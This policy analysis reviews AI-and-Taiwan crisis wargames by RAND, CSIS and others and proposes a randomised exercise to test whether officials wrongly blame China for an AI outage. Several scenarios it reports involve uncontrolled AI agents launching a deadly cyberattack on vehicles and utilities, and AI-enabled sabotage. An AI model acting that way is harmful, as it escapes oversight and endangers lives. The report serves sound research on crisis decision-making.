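RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises on crises involving AGI. In the runs it has described in most detail, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Players need no preparation, and the scenario unfolds over two turns.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. American intelligence first told players that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it called AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

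The players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive lead, as the calculation for preventive war does. Those who expected a first-mover advantage were more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. But the players brought their own beliefs to the exercise, so some may have already favored a hard line on China and used the first-mover argument to support it.

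Those who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. That could be dangerous, because careful procedures give officials time to check a claim. The players wanted a way to check both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement.

Two Moonshots covers AI, but RAND's summary mentions no event near Taiwan. The players heard about the Chinese program before the American company's claim. If the order had been reversed, they might have thought the Chinese program was a reaction to the company.

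*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in these exercises also had to rely on what the AI developer chose to tell them during the crisis, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures for AI up to 2030. The participants did not have to manage a simulated crisis. One recommendation was to consider agreed protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to make accidental escalation less likely. An exercise could test whether leaders would recognize an act of sabotage as limited if it came during a military drill.

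### An attacker nobody could identify

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that began with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. The attack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world.

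In every run the players argued about who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

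The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then, a government that had blamed China might have been sending forces toward Taiwan, and it would have antagonized the country whose help it most needed.

Of these exercises, Robot Insurgency offers the most direct evidence that an AI event could lead to a confrontation over Taiwan. The players brought up the Taiwan Strait even though the scenario contained no Chinese drill. They had some prompting, because the scenario included military options against suspected states and the players worked from courses of action that the organizers had drafted. They were also saying what they would do if China were guilty, not concluding that it was.

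In some other games, with Chinese and Russian scenarios, players did not retaliate quickly because they were unsure who had attacked, according to a report in The Republic of Agora (2025). One player said the team had to "hurry up and wait", doing something forceful while allowing time for an investigation.

The two results are compatible. Doubt about the attacker seems to restrain leaders, so the danger grows when they are confident but wrong. But leaders' doubt about what comes next may have the opposite effect. Smith and colleagues found that players unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned toward more aggressive responses. On day 3 of the invented case, leaders would have both kinds of doubt.

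The Robot Insurgency players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defenses of military networks and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They called these "no-regret" options, but they considered only the consequences for the United States, and Beijing could misread isolating the data centers as preparation for war.

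RAND has run many more of these exercises. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency cover ten runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers another ten, with 119 participants, but those were about a virus made with AI. Girven said a report on the Cyber Surprise scenario would follow, and mentioned that players had faced "geopolitical flashpoints". RAND may therefore already have played something close to the combined case.

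### A quarantine of Taiwan and attacks on American ports

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a Taiwan crisis exercise held on July 21, 2026, in which Democrats and Republicans from two House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, the PLA was holding its largest exercise yet around Taiwan, which amounted to a quarantine of the island. American intelligence had also detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need.

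Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with the computer services that connect shippers to terminals and government customers. In the third, it attacked the data that AI-enabled logistics software uses to schedule cargo, so American planners could no longer trust their information.

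CSIS concludes that Beijing would gain mainly from delay and uncertainty. Leaders would be dealing with port failures just when they had to decide whether China was signaling, preparing for war or already attacking. A delay of three to five days is at least as long as the entire hypothetical scenario, so even a temporary disruption could take up all the time leaders had for their first decisions.

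The delay came from the rules and the token counts, but CSIS inferred that such a delay would confuse leaders. The players also knew from the start that China was preparing cyberattacks. The quarantine and the port failures were parts of one plan, so a team that connected them would have been right. The exercise did not include an ordinary software failure, so it could not show whether lawmakers would blame Beijing for one too.

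Red Kraken had no AGI milestone, but Defense One's (2026) report on the exercise quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, which he called "not very long". A player who believed this might read more into a sudden Chinese breakthrough than the briefing supported.

### Language models as players

CSIS was pleased with how well its agent imitated Beijing, but past operations and published doctrine are poor evidence of what Xi would do in a crisis he has never faced. Two earlier projects compared language models with people in a US-China crisis.

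In December 2023, George Mason University gave the same Taiwan crisis to a committee of people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that played a whole committee by itself. Jacquelyn Schneider designed the original scenario at Stanford's Hoover Institution. An American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese ships blocked other American vessels from reaching it. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm things down. The team playing China backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

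These results are weak evidence that firmness deters China, because each kind of game was played only once. Americans played China, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that these players may have responded as Americans would. The China team was also not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so it may have understood the committee's intentions better than a real Chinese government would. The exercise covers only the Taiwan half of this report's question, because AI was a player in it and no one had to interpret an AI breakthrough or failure.

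Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for *Human vs. Machine* (2024), with 214 national security experts and several language models in a fictional US-China crisis. The people and the models often made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly with the scenario. When a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, they agreed far too easily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

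At George Mason, GPT-4 was more cautious than people, while the models in the larger study could be more aggressive. How warlike an AI player appears probably depends on the model and its instructions, so organizers should be careful about treating its moves as a forecast of Chinese behavior. The lack of real disagreement is an even bigger problem for studying misperception, because a committee's interpretation of a failed cluster may depend on whether one sceptical engineer can change anyone's mind.

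### AI races that reach Taiwan

Intelligence Rising comes closest to combining AI and Taiwan in one game. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they race to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players.

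Taiwan came up often in the games and was important, but it rarely decided the outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward the island, and Chinese forces invaded to take over its chip factories. Losing those factories set American companies back significantly and slowed AI development, but did not stop it.

In quite a few games, the side losing the AI race attacked, often through computer networks, to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran the games. Their concern is weak evidence that the danger is real, because they designed the game and judged the players' moves.

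One session in Paris shows how much a moderator can affect the result. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China about an hour into the game, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. His ruling is plausible, since an embargo would make Taiwan's factories more valuable to Beijing, but other experts could argue that it would make Beijing more careful, because a war might destroy the factories. The ruling reflects Gruetzemacher's judgment and is very little evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an embargo.

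The game is also unsuitable for studying coincidences because each turn lasts two years. The three days of the invented case would fall within a single turn. Players can act in secret, and deception was common, which might well lead teams to blame the wrong opponent. But the facilitators do not include mistaken blame in their list of 12 recurring patterns.

*AI 2027* (2025), a narrative scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes a similar connection. In February 2027 of the scenario, China steals a leading American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The narrator tells readers that each step led to the next, but officials living through these events would have to work that out for themselves, and the same ship movements could have had another cause.

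The US government has also held exercises. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and simulated American and Chinese actions against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

### The missing combination

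| Exercise | AI event | Confrontation over Taiwan | Were they connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Chinese AGI program, American AGI claim | None in RAND's summary | No question to answer |
| Robot Insurgency | Attack by uncontrolled AI agents | None, but players raised it | Only if players blamed China |
| Red Kraken | Attacks on AI-enabled logistics | Quarantine | Yes, through one Chinese plan |
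| George Mason game | None | Naval standoff and blockade | No question to answer |
| Intelligence Rising | Race to transformative AI | Blockade or invasion in some games | Often, through the need for chips |

None of these exercises gave players an AGI claim or a failed cluster within days of a Chinese drill and left them to decide whether the events were connected. The exercise CNAS has proposed might not either, because it is meant to examine how Washington could stop a Chinese AGI project.

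The gap matters because players of the existing games may underestimate how often failures are wrongly linked to an enemy. In Red Kraken, a player who suspected Beijing of everything would have done well. Officials who train only on scenarios in which the enemy is behind each failure may stop checking for ordinary causes, such as a broken pump.

### How much the results can prove

Four runs give little information about how often something happens. If half of all groups of officials would wrongly blame China for an AI accident, four groups in a row would avoid the mistake only about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4), so four good results would be encouraging. But if a quarter of groups would make the mistake, four in a row would still avoid it 32 percent of the time, so the same results would not be very reassuring.

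Robot Insurgency's groups also differed in makeup. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth group but only one of the 12 people in the third. The organizers made small changes to the scenario between runs, which was a sensible way to improve the discussion but makes the runs harder to compare. Intelligence Rising's facilitators filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

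RAND's two scenarios had no control group. If some groups had faced the Los Angeles attack with an identified culprit, or a Taiwan crisis without any attack, Smith and colleagues could have measured how much the uncertainty changed the players' choices. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether players mentioned the Taiwan Strait because of the attack or because people who work on national security in Washington talk about Taiwan anyway.

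Nearly everything China did in these games came from an American or European player, an AI agent or the organizers' script. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list Britain, the United States and Singapore among the locations for Intelligence Rising, but not China. Players in that game usually portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and serious about AI safety. That may be accurate, but it could also reflect the players' own views, since most of them came from circles that worry about AI risk.

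Organizers also choose the events in an exercise. In real life, many unrelated things happen in the same week. In a two-hour exercise, players know that somebody wrote each briefing for a purpose, so they reasonably expect the pieces to fit together. An exercise can therefore encourage players to see links between unrelated events, which is the error that organizers want to study. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which could make them more reckless or less frightened than real leaders.

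Games are still useful for finding arguments and practical problems that planners had missed. The Robot Insurgency players discovered that they did not know which machines they could shut down or who could do it. A government can act on that finding after a single run. Girven says the purpose of RAND's series is preparedness, not prediction. Researchers would need to run something closer to an experiment to learn how likely leaders are to misread a coincidence.

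### An exercise that would test for false links

The basic design needs four versions of the same crisis. One includes news of an unannounced PLA drill around Taiwan, one includes news that a large AI cluster has stopped, one includes both, and one includes neither. Each group is assigned a version at random, with equal odds.

| | Cluster running | Cluster stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No drill | Version A | Version B |
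| Unannounced drill | Version C | Version D |

For American players, the cluster that stops should be American. They would then have to judge whether a rival had attacked them, which is closer to their real jobs than guessing what Xi thinks about a Chinese cluster. Chinese players could play a version in which a Chinese cluster stops during an American naval exercise. If Beijing would not let serving officials take part, the scholars who already hold unofficial AI talks with American counterparts would be reasonable substitutes.

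The organizers should decide the true causes before the first game. In versions B and D, a cooling pump has failed. In C and D, the PLA planned its drill months ago. Players in B and D get the same technical report on the cluster, which does not yet identify the pump as the cause. If players in D are much more likely to think that China sabotaged the cluster, the drill must be the reason.

Players could reasonably raise their estimate of the probability of a Chinese plan somewhat, because a real drill might be weak evidence of one. Every player could be told the normal rate of outages and write down an initial estimate before hearing about the drill or the outage. The arithmetic for coincidences would then give a rough limit on the increase. If outages happen twice a year and the crisis lasts two weeks, a player who started at 1 percent could justify about 11 percent, but not 50 percent.

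The organizers should also record what each group decides to do. Suppose that the share of groups recommending a higher military alert is 5 percent in A, 10 percent in B, 30 percent in C and 60 percent in D. These figures are invented. The outage alone adds 5 points and the drill alone adds 25, so if their effects simply added up, 35 percent of groups in D would recommend the alert. The other 25 points come from the combination:

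(D − C) − (B − A) = (60 − 30) − (10 − 5) = 25

A fifth version, E, would guard against the opposite mistake. It has the same drill and outage as D, but China has sabotaged the cluster, and the technical report contains one extra clue, such as a shutdown command traced to a PLA unit. Good analysts should be much more suspicious in E than in D. Groups that are equally suspicious in both are reacting to the timing and ignoring the evidence, while groups that dismiss the clue in E have missed a real link.

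All versions should include several unrelated events, such as a hurricane, a trade complaint and a product launch, so that players can't assume every item is a clue. Nobody should play twice or know in advance that the exercise is about coincidences. Scorers should not know which version each discussion came from.

The number of games depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the share of players who blame China in version B and p₂ the share in version D. By the usual standards, which accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is, each version needs about this many independent answers:

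n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a quarter of players blame China without the drill and half do so with it, each version needs 55 players to detect the difference. Players who write their answers privately before any discussion can be treated as roughly independent, so five games of 12 players would be enough for each version. All five versions would take 25 games and 300 people, which an organization that has run hundreds of games could easily manage.

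Studying group decisions takes many more participants. A group of 12 people who discuss a decision gives only one independent answer, so the same comparison would need 55 groups in each version. Measuring the extra effect of the combination would take about twice as many groups in each version for an effect of the same size, because it compares four results instead of two. Language models could cheaply play thousands of trial runs to find confusing briefings, but they could not replace the human groups.

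For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian and colleagues at CSIS played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and changed the assumptions between runs. An exercise on false links would use the same method to study the days before anyone knows whether there will be a war.

A final turn could test whether groups change their minds. After players in version D choose a response, they would learn that engineers have found the broken pump. The organizers would then ask them for a new probability and whether they want to cancel the alert. If most players accept the explanation but keep the alert, faster diagnosis would not be enough to end a crisis, and plans would also need expiry dates for precautions.
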